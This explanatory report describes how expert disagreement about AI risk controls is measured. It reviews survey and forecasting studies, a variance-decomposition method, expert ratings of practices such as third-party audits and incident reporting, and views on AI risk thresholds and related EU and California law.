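# Expert disagreement about AI risk controls: how it is measured and what it means for policy

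## How expert disagreement is measured

A risk control is any measure meant to make harm from AI less likely or less severe. Governments often consult AI experts when deciding which controls to require. Researchers collect the experts' views through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting judgements, often probabilities, from people with relevant knowledge. The experts do not always agree, and how much they seem to disagree depends a good deal on who asks them and how.

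A survey with a single yes-or-no question can record experts as being in complete agreement even when they have different reasons for their answers. For example, a government might propose a mandatory third-party audit, which would bar companies from releasing a powerful AI model until an outside body has examined it. Four experts oppose the rule. The first thinks auditors would miss the dangerous abilities they are looking for. The second thinks auditors would find them, but that months of delay would cost too much. The third would support the rule if a public agency ran the audits, instead of firms that the developers pay. The fourth does not dispute anyone's estimates of the benefit or the cost, but does not think that much safety is worth that much money.

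### Facts and values

Whether auditors can detect a dangerous ability is a question of fact, which evidence could settle in principle even if nobody has that evidence yet. How long a society should delay useful products to slightly reduce the chance of disaster is a question of value, and two people with identical forecasts can answer it differently. Who should run the audits involves both kinds of question, because it depends partly on which body has the skill and partly on who ought to hold the power.

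Researchers can distinguish disagreement about a policy's effects from disagreement about whether to adopt it by asking about each separately. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this for six economic policies in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The study comes largely from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that collects and scores predictions. Respondents forecast how each policy would affect economic growth and the share of adults in the labour force, then said whether it should go ahead. Economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any other policy, by one to two percentage points in 2030 depending on how fast AI advances, but only 13.7% supported it. They expected more generous unemployment insurance to have no effect on either measure, but 62.3% supported it.

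Among the general public, 57.1% wanted the job guarantee, about four times the economists' figure, although the two groups' baseline forecasts for growth and participation differed only modestly. Differences in values may not explain the whole gap, because growth and participation are only two of the things a job guarantee might affect. The two groups may also disagree about what the jobs would be like or what the programme would do to private employers. But the separate questions show that economists were not rejecting the policy because they thought it would fail to bring people into work.

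A survey about an audit rule could first ask by what percentage the rule would cut serious harm, then what it would cost, and finally whether a government should require it. The item "governments should require third-party audits" combines all three questions into one.

### Four instruments

The simplest method is a one-off survey that asks many people the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. A sample that large allows comparisons between subgroups and makes it harder to mistake the views of a few outspoken people for those of the profession. But a one-off survey records opinions at only one point in time, and a respondent who has never thought about audits counts as much as one who has designed them. Researchers also can't tell which opinions would survive a good counterargument. Repeating the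 questions shows how opinions change, though it doesn't solve the other two problems. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its panel's first survey, about AI's impact on society by 2040.

A Delphi study runs in several anonymous rounds. Participants see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own, so those who still disagree at the end have at least seen the other side's case. Anonymity keeps junior participants from simply deferring to famous ones. Convergence is hard to interpret, because participants may have been persuaded by a good argument or may only have drifted toward the middle. The design of the questions also affects what a study can measure. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged risks under "business as usual" and again under "pragmatic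 mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by companies and governments. Comparing the two can show how much experts expect from a package of controls, but not how much they expect from a single control such as audits.

Exchanging reasons may also change experts' views very little. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, the XPT, in which experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated catastrophic risks and tried to persuade each other. According to the institute's summary, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite cash incentives for persuading others. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of work by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a later, smaller and more intensive project by the institute, with 22 people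 whom the organisers chose because they disagreed. Studying such a group can help explain why people disagree, but it can't be used to estimate how many do.

In probability elicitation, researchers ask experts for numerical estimates about precisely defined outcomes. The largest continuing example on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Its members answer five or six questions roughly every month. They estimate the chance of an event for some questions, and for others they estimate a quantity by giving three values that they think have a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of being too high. Each question comes with written rules for deciding the correct answer later.

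Forecasts can be checked against outcomes, so they provide information that opinions do not. In a survey wave from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though on a small set of fifteen problems, of which it solved five. The median would have been just as wrong if the experts had agreed more closely, so agreement among experts does not guarantee accuracy.

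Most questions about risk controls are hard to score. Nobody can check a forecast that audits would cut harm by 40% unless a government requires audits and somebody can work out what would have happened without them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists forecast when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. That forecast can eventually be scored, but it concerns whether a control will be adopted, not whether it would work.

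Misreadings are also hard to see in survey numbers. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question on AI tutoring because too many respondents had misunderstood it. Another question asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of the period, and the paper reports the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. These are different quantities, because a person could expect 23% of panellists to choose "rapid progress" and be quite sure that most would not. One commenter on a forum post about the problem, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, partly defends such wording, arguing that researchers often ask about other people's answers to get more honest ones.

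A comment docket is the public file of written responses to a government's request for views. Anyone may write in, usually under their own name or their employer's. Dockets give officials more full arguments, technical detail and information about who stands to gain or lose than the other instruments do. But the respondents are not a representative sample, because the docket does not record the views of people who stayed silent, and one organised campaign can produce hundreds of letters. Respondents also often address different versions of the proposal. A count of letters for and against an audit rule therefore shows only who chose to write, not how opinion is divided more widely.

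### Who counts as an expert

Judging the audit rule requires several kinds of knowledge. A machine learning researcher may know whether tests can find a dangerous ability but have no special insight into the cost of delay. An accountant who has spent twenty years watching auditors depend on their clients' fees may know more than a researcher or an economist about who should run the audits. The claim that "AI experts support audits" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which kinds of experts were surveyed.

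Even when the invitation list is sensible, experts who reply to a survey may differ from those who don't. LEAP's first three surveys drew on 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI catastrophe, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. (The definition is broad and includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.) Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to answers from groups that had replied too rarely, their aggregate results barely changed.

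That is reassuring about effective altruism and lab employment, but less so about anything the organisers did not measure, such as how strongly people already felt about the subject. In the economists' study, a smaller share of those contacted reached the final sample. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and ended with 121, about one in forty. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those on the original list. Reweighting by experience and continent again made little difference.

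Language models told to play different experts cost less than a human panel, but they appear to be poorly suited to studying disagreement. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) compared AI personas with human forecasters on economic variables such as growth and unemployment. The personas were often about as accurate as the humans, but their forecasts barely differed, whatever characters the prompts gave them. The middle half of their forecasts mostly fell within 0.001 percentage points of one another, roughly a hundredth of the human spread.

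### What an agreement scale records

Surveys about specific controls tend to present a statement and ask respondents to rate it on a five-point scale of strongly disagree (−2), disagree (−1), neutral (0), agree (1) and strongly agree (2). Researchers usually report at least one of three figures. The percentage agreeing is the share of respondents who chose 1 or 2. The mean agreement score is the average answer. The standard deviation measures how far answers spread around the mean, and is the square root of the average squared distance from it.

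Each figure alone can mislead, as four imaginary panels of ten experts show.

| Answers on the audit rule | Percentage agreeing | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten neutral | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Five strongly disagree, five strongly agree | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| Ten agree | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Five neutral, five strongly agree | 50% | 1 | 1 |

A mean rating of 0 can occur when experts are all indifferent or when they are evenly split between support and opposition. When 50% of experts agree, the other half may strongly disagree or not disagree at all.

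The standard deviation has less room to vary when the mean is near either end of the scale. On a scale from −2 to 2, ratings with a mean of *m* cannot have a standard deviation above the square root of 4 − *m*². This maximum falls from 2 at a mean of 0 to about 0.87 at a mean of 1.8. A low standard deviation on a very popular control therefore partly reflects the scale's upper limit of 2.

The scale also doesn't measure confidence. An expert who picks "agree" may be certain that audits help a little, or may think they could help enormously or do nothing.

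### Disagreement between people, uncertainty within them

To capture that difference, researchers need a range from each expert as well as a best guess. Suppose experts estimate the percentage by which an audit rule would cut harm, and each gives a central value and a standard deviation. Now pick an expert at random, draw one value from that expert's range, and repeat many times. The draws form a pooled distribution. Its variance (the standard deviation squared) splits exactly into two parts:

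total variance = average of individual variances + variance of individual means

With *n* experts of equal weight, where expert *i* has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and μ̄ is the average of the means, this becomes

Var = (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ² + (1/*n*) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The σ term is uncertainty within people, and the μ term is disagreement between them. Statisticians call the identity the law of total variance.

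Suppose two experts' estimates centre on 20 and 60, each with a standard deviation of 5. Each has a variance of 25, so the average variance is also 25. The overall mean is 40 and each expert's mean is 20 away from it, so the variance between their means is 20² = 400. The total variance is 25 + 400 = 425. If both experts instead centre on 40 with a standard deviation of 20.6, their average variance is about 425 and the variance between their means is 0, so the total is again about 425.

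A policymaker who saw only the pooled spread could not tell these two pairs of experts apart, but only the experts who estimate 20% and 60% disagree. Their ranges hardly overlap, so either one of them is badly wrong or they have different audits in mind, and it would be worth spending an afternoon to find out which. The two who estimate 40% are both very unsure, and each would allow for anything from almost no effect to a cut of about 80%.

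The formula counts only differences between means. If two experts' forecasts both have a mean of 40, the measured disagreement is zero, even if one expert is sure the answer is close to 40 and the other thinks it could be anything. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) shows that the same kind of split holds for a wider family of measures, including some that compare whole distributions and would register this difference in certainty.

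### The split in two forecasting studies

Murphy and colleagues apply the formula to LEAP. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three values, pool the curves, and divide the variance into disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert. Across all the questions that allowed people to express uncertainty, disagreement accounted for 51% of the variance and individual uncertainty for 49%.

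The share of variance that comes from disagreement differs by question. For the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, the median forecast was 18% and disagreement made up 47% of the variance. For the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, disagreement made up 59% for 2030 and 52% for 2040. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, so little of the disagreement is between professions. The forecast curves involve some guesswork because the experts gave no information about the outer quarters of their range, but a cruder check on the work-hours question gives a similar result. The middle half of the experts' central estimates ran from 9% to 30%, about as wide as the typical expert's own middle range of 9% to 28%.

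Karger and colleagues found considerably less disagreement relative to uncertainty in the economists' study. The table gives the share of total variance in the forecasts that came from differences between economists.

| Outcome | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 16% | 20% |
| Labour force participation | 12% | 40% |
| Median household income | 7% | 32% |
| Unemployment | 16% | 25% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 14% | 19% |

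On the main outcomes, around 80% of the total variance was uncertainty within each economist's own forecast. The share due to disagreement depends on the panel. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement accounted for about 62% of the variance among the study's AI industry and policy professionals, compared with 40% among its economists.

It is not clear why LEAP's figure is so much higher. Its questions were about the uptake of new technologies, where there is little history to go on, whereas the economists forecast familiar statistics with decades of data in front of them. Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents may have relied too heavily on those data. Whatever the reason, there is no standard ratio of disagreement to uncertainty that a policymaker could apply to audits.

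The economists' study also separated two sources of disagreement, which would be useful for research on risk controls. Respondents made forecasts for a world of rapid AI progress as well as for the future overall, and gave the odds of rapid progress. The researchers could then compare disagreement about how capable AI will become with disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy. For GDP growth in 2030, disagreement about effects within a given scenario made up 16.1% of total variance, and disagreement tied to the scenarios themselves only 0.3%. People who argue about audits might similarly agree on how dangerous the models are but disagree about what an auditor could do about it, or the reverse.

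Karger and colleagues caution that two people who both imagine "rapid progress" may picture different machines, so some apparent disagreement about effects may be disagreement about what the label means. "Mandatory audit" is at least as vague, since it could mean a week with a questionnaire or three months with full access to the model. Neither study has applied the split to a safety rule of this kind, and nobody can compute it afterwards from an agreement scale, because the respondents never gave a range.

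## Two surveys that rated long lists of safety measures

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on what the leading AI companies should do to make their work safer. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) ran the survey in the spring of 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. They invited 92 people, mostly from AI companies, universities, think tanks and other non-profits, and 51 replied.

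The survey had 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The labs were companies that aim to build it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, plus Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research. Respondents had to answer 30 of the statements and could skip the other 20. They rated each one on the five-point scale from −2 to 2 or chose "I don't know".

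### What labs should do

Support was very high. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and only 4.6% disagreed. The paper highlights five practices that 98% supported:

- assessing a powerful model's risks before releasing it
- testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people
- commissioning third-party audits of models before release
- restricting who can use a powerful model and how
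- hiring external red teams, outsiders who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

Two other practices reached 98%, with slightly lower mean scores: monitoring how people use released models, and reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it.

98% of the 51 respondents is all but one person. On audits, 43 strongly agreed, seven somewhat agreed and one somewhat disagreed. The table shows that result alongside the seven statements with the lowest mean scores.

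| Practice | Agree | Disagree | Don't know | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party audits before release | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.80 | 0.5 |
| Adopt an enterprise risk management framework | 56.9% | 5.9% | 25.5% | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| Treat a lab's internal use of a model like an external release | 77.8% | 8.3% | 2.8% | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Notify a government body before release | 72.5% | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.90 | 1.0 |
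| Notify people whom a model will harm | 55.6% | 5.6% | 22.2% | 0.89 | 1.0 |
| Let other labs' researchers examine a model before release | 59.0% | 15.4% | 17.9% | 0.72 | 1.1 |
| Avoid releasing models far more capable than existing ones | 56.8% | 16.2% | 10.8% | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| Notify other labs before release | 42.1% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 0.44 | 1.0 |

Notifying other labs was the only practice without majority support, though only five of the 38 people who answered disagreed with it. Sixteen agreed, 11 were neutral and six didn't know. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have thought the practice unworkable. Participants at a workshop that GovAI held during the survey mentioned that competition law may discourage labs from cooperating.

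The "don't know" answers affect how to interpret the other low scores. A quarter of respondents did not know whether labs should adopt an enterprise risk management framework, a company-wide system for identifying and handling risks. Schuett and colleagues think many had never come across the term, and say they should have explained it better. Of the 38 people who gave an opinion, 29 (76%) agreed. The published figure of 56.9% includes the "don't know" answers in the total, so it partly reflects how familiar respondents were with the term.

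The statement about avoiding large jumps in capability had the highest rate of disagreement, at 16.2%, and the widest spread of answers, possibly because it would have required a lab to hold back a much better product. Seven of 51 respondents also disagreed that labs should keep the weights of powerful models closed unless they can show that releasing them openly is safe enough, while 43 agreed.

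### Did lab staff agree more?

The paper reports that respondents from AI labs had a mean agreement score of 1.54 across all the statements, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. The gap between lab staff and each of the other groups was statistically significant. In *New Survey*, a summary for general readers, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues concluded that the experts closest to the technology appeared to agree most.

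This finding is doubtful because it does not match the mean scores that the paper gives for each group on every practice. Averaged over the 50 practices, those scores are about 1.42 for lab staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society. Some of the discrepancy may arise because the practice-by-practice figures cover two fewer academics and two fewer people from civil society than the headline comparison. But both calculations include 25 lab staff, and the lab figures still differ.

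The groups also scored some individual practices differently, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Lab staff were less supportive than others of telling a government body before releasing a powerful model (a mean of 0.55, against 1.45 for academics and 1.00 for civil society). They were also less supportive of pausing development when a lab finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities (1.36, against 1.91 for both other groups). They were much more supportive of letting researchers from other labs examine a model before release (1.22, against 0.33 for academics and 0.17 for civil society). Lab staff may prefer scrutiny by their peers to obligations towards governments, but each of the other groups had eleven people or fewer, so the pattern could easily be chance.

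### Which measures reduce which risks

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. Unlike GovAI's survey the year before, it asked them to explain their answers and to say which dangers each measure would reduce. The experts came from five fields: AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

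Each expert rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four "systemic risks", the EU AI Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models. The four were disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN threats, and harmful bias and discrimination. This made 108 ratings per person. Experts could also choose "I don't know" or "not feasible" and add written comments, which came to about 120 pages in total.

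The table gives the percentage who somewhat or strongly agreed, for the three top-rated measures and five others.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 82% | 70% | 86% | 78% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% |
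| Whistleblower protections | 72% | 66% | 75% | 70% |
| Capability restrictions | 72% | 49% | 75% | 33% |
| Registering large training runs in advance | 42% | 32% | 46% | 34% |
| Harmlessness training | 37% | 37% | 46% | 51% |
| Unlearning techniques | 37% | 16% | 50% | 26% |

Depending on the risk, 70–91% of experts supported incident reporting, 70–86% supported pre-deployment risk assessment and 62–87% supported third-party audits. The three measures with the least support were harmlessness training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful outputs; unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model; and registration of large training runs. Registration was the only measure with less than 50% support for each of the four risks.

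Low agreement again partly reflects uncertainty. About 30% of experts didn't know whether unlearning would help protect critical sectors, while 37% thought it would.

Experts' ratings of some measures depended heavily on the type of risk, which a question about "AI risk" in general would not have shown. Three-quarters of experts thought that restricting a model's capabilities would reduce CBRN threats, but only a third thought it would reduce bias. This may be because a developer can try to stop a model from helping with a particular task, such as making a pathogen, whereas bias can show up in almost any task. Ratings of whistleblower protections varied by only nine percentage points across risks, perhaps because an employee can report any kind of problem. Every measure in the table scored lower for democratic processes than for CBRN threats.

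The figures for each of the four risks include ratings from all 76 experts, not just specialists in that risk. Only about 16% of the sample, or 12 people, specialised in CBRN threats, so most of the 87% who said that audits would reduce those threats were experts in something else.

Answers about registering training runs also depend heavily on the question. In the GovAI survey, 78% agreed that labs should register large training runs with a government body. Different samples may explain some of the gap between that figure and the later survey's 32–46%. But somebody can also favour registration because it is cheap and keeps officials informed, without expecting it to make an attack on a power grid much less likely.

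### Who was invited

GovAI looked for people with track records in AGI safety and governance. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their list probably favoured experts they already knew, and that those who replied may differ from those who didn't. They say future surveys should include people from fields such as safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power, and people earlier in their careers.

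Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AI labs. Among the 33 who let GovAI publish their names, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at GovAI. Respondents' answers do not necessarily reflect their employers' positions. Given how GovAI selected people, the lab staff were probably mostly employees who work on safety or policy, so their answers are weak evidence of the views of the executives who would have to delay a product.

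The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes reviews of research, obtained two reviews of the paper. One reviewer worried that the sample contained too many people who already favoured strict safety norms. The other noted that some of the statements described things labs were already doing or planning, so lab staff were in effect being asked to endorse their employers' practices. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) reports that both reviewers nonetheless rated the paper highly, and discloses that the second review involved a minor conflict of interest.

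The later survey had the opposite imbalance, with few respondents from industry. Uuk and colleagues approached 303 people, and a quarter of them replied. Industry experts made up 17.2% of those approached but only 7.9% of those who replied. Six of about 52 took part, or roughly one in nine, compared with more than one in four of the academics and non-profit staff. Uuk and colleagues say the results may therefore miss practical knowledge about implementing the measures, and may overrepresent the people most worried about AI. Three of the six authors were at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI regulation.

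Pre-deployment risk assessments and third-party audits ranked near the top in both surveys, even though one had many respondents from AI companies and the other had very few. This makes it less likely that support for these measures depends on where respondents worked. The surveys could still share a bias, because both drew heavily on people who study AI risk for a living and Noemi Dreksler worked on both papers.

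### Agreement without costs

Many of the GovAI statements are hard to disagree with, such as that labs should establish "appropriate" safety restrictions, take "adequate" measures against espionage, and pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Two people who agree with the last statement may disagree completely about which capabilities are dangerous enough. A later survey on thresholds addressed this problem.

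Support was lower for statements that named a specific restriction. "Appropriate safety restrictions" had a mean score of 1.80, while releasing models in stages scored 1.33. Keeping powerful models closed unless they are demonstrably safe to open scored 1.25, and considering release only through an interface the lab controls scored 1.19. Schuett and colleagues suspect that these proposals were still too general, because the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances. But the scores also fit a simpler explanation, that people endorse restrictions in principle more readily than any particular restriction.

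Respondents spent little time on each statement. The median completion time was 11 minutes, or about 22 seconds per statement for someone who answered only the 30 compulsory ones and 13 seconds for someone who answered all 50.

The statements also didn't mention the practices' downsides. One of the Unjournal's reviewers asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits if these significantly delayed product releases. The survey didn't measure this, so a respondent who would accept a six-month delay and one who would accept only a week could both choose "strongly agree".

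Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the abstract wording probably raised agreement, that they don't know why people answered as they did, and that they did not specify when labs should start following the practices. Some respondents may have had the next year in mind and others a time when AGI is close. They nevertheless call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because they wanted to find practices with enough support to be worth working out in detail. The survey achieved that aim, but it is much weaker evidence that the same experts would support any particular rule once somebody had written it.

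The later survey was more precise about benefits but left out the difficulties of putting a measure into practice. Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This is a sensible way to separate a measure's potential from the quality of its enforcement, but it also removes some of the main reasons for doubting audits. The first expert in the earlier example, who opposes an audit rule because auditors would miss dangerous abilities, would have to assume that auditors would find them.

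Experts raised those doubts again in their written comments. They pointed out that auditors had no standard methods for evaluating models and would need expertise and independence. Several said that the value of a risk assessment depends heavily on who conducts it, since a company's own assessors may have an interest in approving a release. Many compared incident reporting favourably with aviation's systems, though one expert warned that poor management could overwhelm the recipients with information. An official deciding whether to require a measure needs to know how likely these problems are, but the ratings are based on the assumption that they won't occur.

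Uuk and colleagues list several limitations of their study, including the assumption that the measures would be carried out well, possible response bias, and too few respondents from industry. They call for research on practical obstacles such as limited resources and regulatory capacity.

The paper reports that at least 91% of experts thought each measure technically feasible. It bases this on the fact that no more than about 9% chose "not feasible" for any measure. Experts could choose that option, in place of a rating, if they thought scientific or technical understanding was too poor for the measure to work reliably. Anyone who instead chose "I don't know" or "strongly disagree" was therefore counted as thinking the measure feasible. The result shows that few experts considered any given measure technically impossible, but the rest had not necessarily considered how to carry it out and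 concluded that companies could.

Agreement ratings also don't measure how large a benefit experts expect, and that could entirely determine whether an audit is worth a month's delay.

GovAI asked experts what labs should do, while Uuk and colleagues asked them to forecast the effects of a measure if the law required it. Neither survey asked whether governments should require any of the measures. An expert can believe that every lab should commission audits and still oppose a law that forces them to. Uuk and colleagues recommend that regulation mandate incident reporting and independent oversight, which may be right but doesn't follow from the ratings alone.

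### Choosing ten measures

Uuk and colleagues also asked each expert to select the ten measures, out of 27, that would together reduce systemic risk most. Experts therefore had to choose between measures, which neither set of ratings required. Almost two-thirds of experts selected third-party audits, more than any other measure. Incident reporting and pre-deployment risk assessment were also among the most popular, each selected by more than 40%.

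The 40% mark is only slightly above chance. If everyone had chosen ten of the 27 measures at random, each measure would have appeared on about 37% of the lists. Audits were far above that level, so their high rating was not just a result of experts approving of everything.

Prohibiting high-stakes applications of AI ranked higher in the lists of ten than in the individual ratings, while giving vetted outside researchers access to models ranked lower. Uuk and colleagues suggest that experts consider prohibitions more effective when combined with other measures.

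Strength of feeling could also explain the change. For risks to critical sectors, 61% agreed that prohibitions would be effective, including 33% who strongly agreed. Sharing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, had more support overall, at 67%, but only 21% strongly agreed. The percentage agreeing counts mild and strong support equally, while a list of ten favours measures that some people feel strongly about, even if others dislike them.

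The lists bring the survey closer to a real policy decision, but they still leave out the money and time each measure would take. A whistleblower policy and a pre-release audit each take one of the ten places, although the audit could delay a product for months and the policy would not. Experts with ten places to fill also have no reason to leave one empty, even if they think only six measures are worth having. Giving respondents a fixed budget, or a maximum delay, to divide among the measures would have shown more about the trade-offs they would accept.

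### What the law now requires

Both surveys came before the main laws on the most capable AI models took effect. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found that OpenAI had announced plans to commission third-party audits, but found no similar statements from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Uuk and colleagues wrote their paper in 2024 to inform a code of practice that the EU was preparing under its AI Act.

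Two of the three top-rated measures in the later survey have since become legal duties in the EU. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and to report serious incidents to regulators. It does not require a third-party audit before every release, but the voluntary code of practice commits companies that sign it to using independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when they cannot find qualified ones.

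California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, follows a similar pattern. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but they are not required to use any.

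## A survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems

A threshold is a predefined point above which a developer has to take further precautions. Setting thresholds is one way to decide in advance which capabilities are "sufficiently dangerous", a question that GovAI's 2023 survey left open. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) asked experts which kinds of threshold advanced AI needs, who should set them and what should happen when a model passes one. Its authors came from GovAI, the University of Oxford and OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy platform.

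The survey invited 379 people in the autumn of 2024. Of these, 268 belonged to OECD.AI's network of experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. In total, 166 people took part and 116 finished. Among those who finished, about a quarter worked in academia, a quarter in the public sector, and a fifth each in the private sector and civil society. Participants rated up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2 and could skip any of them. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

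### Four kinds of threshold

The survey distinguished four kinds of threshold. The last column of the table gives the mean agreement that some thresholds should take each form.

| Kind | What it measures | Example | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute threshold | Computation used to train the model | Extra duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | 0.28 |
| Capability threshold | A dangerous ability, together with the safeguards it calls for | A model that could help a novice make a pathogen needs strong protection against theft and misuse | 1.13 |
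| Red line | An ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | No model may be able to copy itself without human approval | 1.01 |
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | The chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people must stay below one in a million per year | 1.07 |

The compute example is the EU AI Act's rule. The red line comes from a 2024 statement by Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and the other two examples are invented.

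A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but the estimate is a weak guide to what the model will do. Capability thresholds and red lines depend on tests of the model itself. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have published safety frameworks that contain thresholds. Risk thresholds are closest to what a regulator cares about, and nuclear power and aviation have long used them. They are also the hardest to apply to AI, because they require estimating the probability of disasters that have never happened. One participant in the consultation complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

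Different kinds of thresholds can be used together. A regulator could use compute to decide which models to test for dangerous capabilities, and choose which capabilities to test for based on which would raise the risk too high. Respondents liked the idea of using different thresholds for different purposes (1.13), but were lukewarm about using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds (0.56).

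### Who should set and check them

Respondents agreed most strongly that outside parties should be able to verify whether a model has passed a threshold (1.56), and next that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). The second statement is hard to deny, since it is only about what is possible. But respondents also agreed that AI companies may play down risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold (1.44).

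Respondents firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), even as a temporary arrangement until governments take over (−1.03). They also opposed governments setting them alone, though less strongly (−0.42). They wanted a panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). Having governments set outer limits and companies fill in the details got a neutral score (−0.03), perhaps partly because it leaves out academia and civil society, where nearly half of those who finished the survey worked.

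Respondents to both previous surveys rated third-party audits highly, but those surveys did not specify who the auditors would be. In this survey, accredited third parties scored 1.28 as verifiers. The score fell to 0.46 when the statement allowed auditors with or without accreditation, and answers to that statement were among the most spread out in the survey. State bodies scored 0.89 and companies checking themselves scored 0.79, so many respondents seem to have accepted self-assessment as long as it was not the only check.

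Respondents agreed much less on how to choose a threshold. They thought that thresholds should rest on explicit arguments (1.42), but no method of justifying a risk threshold scored close to that. Expert opinion scored 0.63, adapting thresholds from other industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. Copying the level of risk that people accept in everyday activities such as driving scored −0.02. For capability thresholds, respondents more clearly favoured threat models (1.05), which describe step by step how a capability could lead to harm.

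Many respondents had no view on how many thresholds there should be. About 14% didn't know whether there should be at least two tiers of compute threshold, and another 24% were neutral. This partly explains the low average on that statement (0.24), and Schuett and colleagues describe respondents as uncertain about the number of tiers.

### What compute thresholds are for

Respondents disagreed most about whether some thresholds should be defined by training compute, with a standard deviation of 0.97. The split is real but fairly mild. If half of the respondents had somewhat agreed and half had somewhat disagreed, the standard deviation would have been 1. The most divisive statement in GovAI's 2023 survey had a standard deviation of 1.2.

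Support for compute thresholds depended on how they would be used. Respondents agreed that compute thresholds should not be used alone to decide whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, because compute is an imperfect proxy for risk (1.20). They moderately supported using them to identify models that need further scrutiny (0.68), and agreed more strongly that a company should carry out additional risk assessments if its model crosses a compute threshold (0.97).

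Respondents supported the consequences of a compute threshold more than the threshold itself. These answers are compatible, because someone can doubt that a rule is worth making and still have a view on what companies should do once it exists. The two statements also had different sets of respondents, since around 150 people answered the first and fewer than 120 answered the second, which came near the end of the survey.

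Two analysts read the comments from the written consultation and counted how many participants raised each point. Twenty-five participants wrote that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 wrote that a compute threshold can quickly go out of date. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models it was meant for. Developers might also design their models to stay just under the threshold. In favor of using compute, 19 participants pointed out that it gives a rough guide to capability before a model exists, and 12 that it can be measured.

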